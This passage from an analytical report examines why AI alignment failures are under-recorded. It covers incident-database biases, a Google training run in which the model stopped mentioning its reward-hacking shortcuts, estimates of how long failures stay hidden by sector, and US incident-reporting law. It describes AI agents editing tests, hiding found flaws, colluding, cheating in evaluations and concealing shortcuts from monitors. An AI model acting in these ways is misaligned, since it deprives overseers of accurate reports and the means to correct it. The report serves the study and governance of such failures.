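Alignment failures in ordinary use should mostly be among the 92 failures without an attacker. In 82 of these, the AI system took the harmful action. Of those, 44 involved physical machines that do not use generative AI, which leaves 38 for the kind of agents that companies use for office work. Some of those 38 were probably simple mistakes rather than alignment failures.

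These cases are too few to show which field has the highest failure rate. The registry also sorts events by type of system, such as coding agent or browser agent, rather than by industry. The four incidents above fit the prediction that common, cheap work produces the first visible failures, but the same pattern could appear if programmers were more likely than other workers to publicise failures.

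The registry's contents depend heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 events in which a generative system acted, 75 came from a single research website, and none of those involved real harm. Without them, the share of events with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. Fully autonomous systems did harm in 54% of their recorded cases, compared with 8% for assistants. Kumar and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to autonomy, because many of the assistant cases were weaknesses that researchers had found before anyone was hurt. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

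*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a different definition, counting only cases in which a real agent failed while dealing with people, and keeps 695 of 3,754 records from two general incident databases. Part of its search targeted incidents involving 98 named products, so it probably found failures of well-known products more readily than failures of agents that companies had built for themselves.

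Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it has to survive, somebody has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases reaching each filter pass it, 1,000 failures produce about 16 entries. If 80% pass, they produce about 262. Two fields with the same number of failures could therefore differ nearly 17-fold in their number of database entries.

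Public collections of AI incidents are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to an identifiable English speaker. A deleted database is therefore more likely to be recorded than a contract clause that slowly costs a client money. A small group of people also does much of the collecting. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the submissions to the AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections.

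Counting entries can be misleading even when the harm is well known. Mengesha and colleagues searched that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, which together represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000 conversations.

They recommend estimating changes in harm and changes in use separately. For example, if harm doubles while use triples, the harm per use has fallen by a third. This comparison is more dependable than the raw count as long as reporting habits stay about the same. But for most AI systems, nobody outside the developer knows how much people use them.

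### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent may change a test so that faulty code passes.

In October 2026 Google described a small training run that had accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

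The table applies this to a model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, assuming the 26% rise in signs of hacking meant 26% more shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model took 26% more shortcuts, but the chance of detecting each one fell from 89% to 64%. A user who caught every shortcut the model mentioned would therefore have seen about 10% fewer. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have been misled even more, because those words had become less than half as common.

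The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google did not use the affected run in any model it released, so the percentages may not apply to products.

The quickest way for a user to check an agent's work is to read the agent's own summary, but a summary that mentions no problems may mean that the agent had none or that it left them out. To tell which, the user needs evidence the agent does not control, such as tests it cannot edit, a bank's record of payments or a court's database of cases.

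### How soon each kind of work would reveal a failure

Automatic monitors miss many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. How soon a failure is noticed therefore depends partly on whether it affects somebody who can recognise it and has a reason to complain. The table gives rough estimates of detection times based on how each kind of work is organised, because nobody seems to have measured them across all kinds.

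| Work | A failure that shows early | A failure that could stay hidden | What helps to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research at AI companies | Broken code, within minutes | A skewed safety test, for months or longer | Only the company can see the work |
| Security searches | A made-up flaw, within days | A real flaw the agent does not report, for years | Most searches find nothing anyway |
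| Trading | A large loss, within hours | Collusion, for years | The firm makes money |
| Legal work | An invented citation, within weeks | A document the agent leaves out, perhaps forever | Client confidentiality |
| Customer service | A refused refund, within days | Small overcharges, for months | Customers give up or do not notice |
| Physical work | A collision, within seconds | Skipped maintenance, until something breaks | Nobody inspects the result |

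Customer service should produce many visible alignment failures because it involves so many conversations. Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million in its first month. If 0.1% of them had contained an alignment failure and customers had noticed one failure in ten, they would have seen 230. Most would have been minor, and many customers would have mistaken them for ordinary errors.

In security work, an alignment failure can look exactly like a normal result. If only one run in 400 finds a serious flaw, an agent that finds one and hides it gives the same report as the 399 runs that found nothing. A company can test for this by planting known flaws and counting how many the agent reports, but this test would miss an agent that recognised the planted flaws and reported only those.

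Failures that lose money, such as Knight Capital's, are easier to notice than profitable ones, such as collusion. Lawyers quickly find an opponent's invented citations, but they can't see the advice an agent gives the other side.

Secrecy probably matters most inside AI companies. METR caught agents cheating in the NanoGPT speedrun because it designed the test, and it published what happened. When agents cheat in a developer's own research, employees may fix the problem without anyone outside the company finding out. The first failures the public sees will probably be in coding and customer service, but some of the most important early failures, such as a skewed safety test, could stay hidden inside AI companies unless a law requires disclosure or an outside tester reveals them.

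### What developers must report

Two American states have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report some of these failures to state officials. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of the New York law adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident.

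| Incident | Harm required before the developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or copies them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
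| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the deception clause is the only one that applies before anybody is hurt. The clause covers the kind of alignment failure that worries safety researchers most, but only when a model deceives its own developer, not a customer. It also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

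None of the four software incidents above would qualify, since they injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and did not involve deceiving the developer. The silent shortcuts in Google's training run probably wouldn't either, because a small experimental run is unlikely to raise catastrophic risk by much.

Most failures in finance and law would also fall outside these rules. Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold. Even a larger trading loss would count only if the model had helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The rules also require the developer to report, rather than the bank or law firm that uses the agent, and the developer may never learn what happened at a customer's office.

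California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, while New York allows 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, that can be a law enforcement or public safety agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

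The laws do cover some work inside AI companies. Under SB 53, an incident report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that both laws leave developers considerable freedom over what to include in such reports.

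The California and New York laws both exempt incident reports from public records requests, so the public will learn much less than the state does. California will publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027, and New York from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These combined figures could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but may not show what kind of work the agents were doing.

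California's 15-day reporting deadline starts running only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents closely will therefore have more to report than an equally unsafe company that barely monitors them. If officials treat a high number of reports as a sign that a developer is dangerous, they will discourage monitoring.
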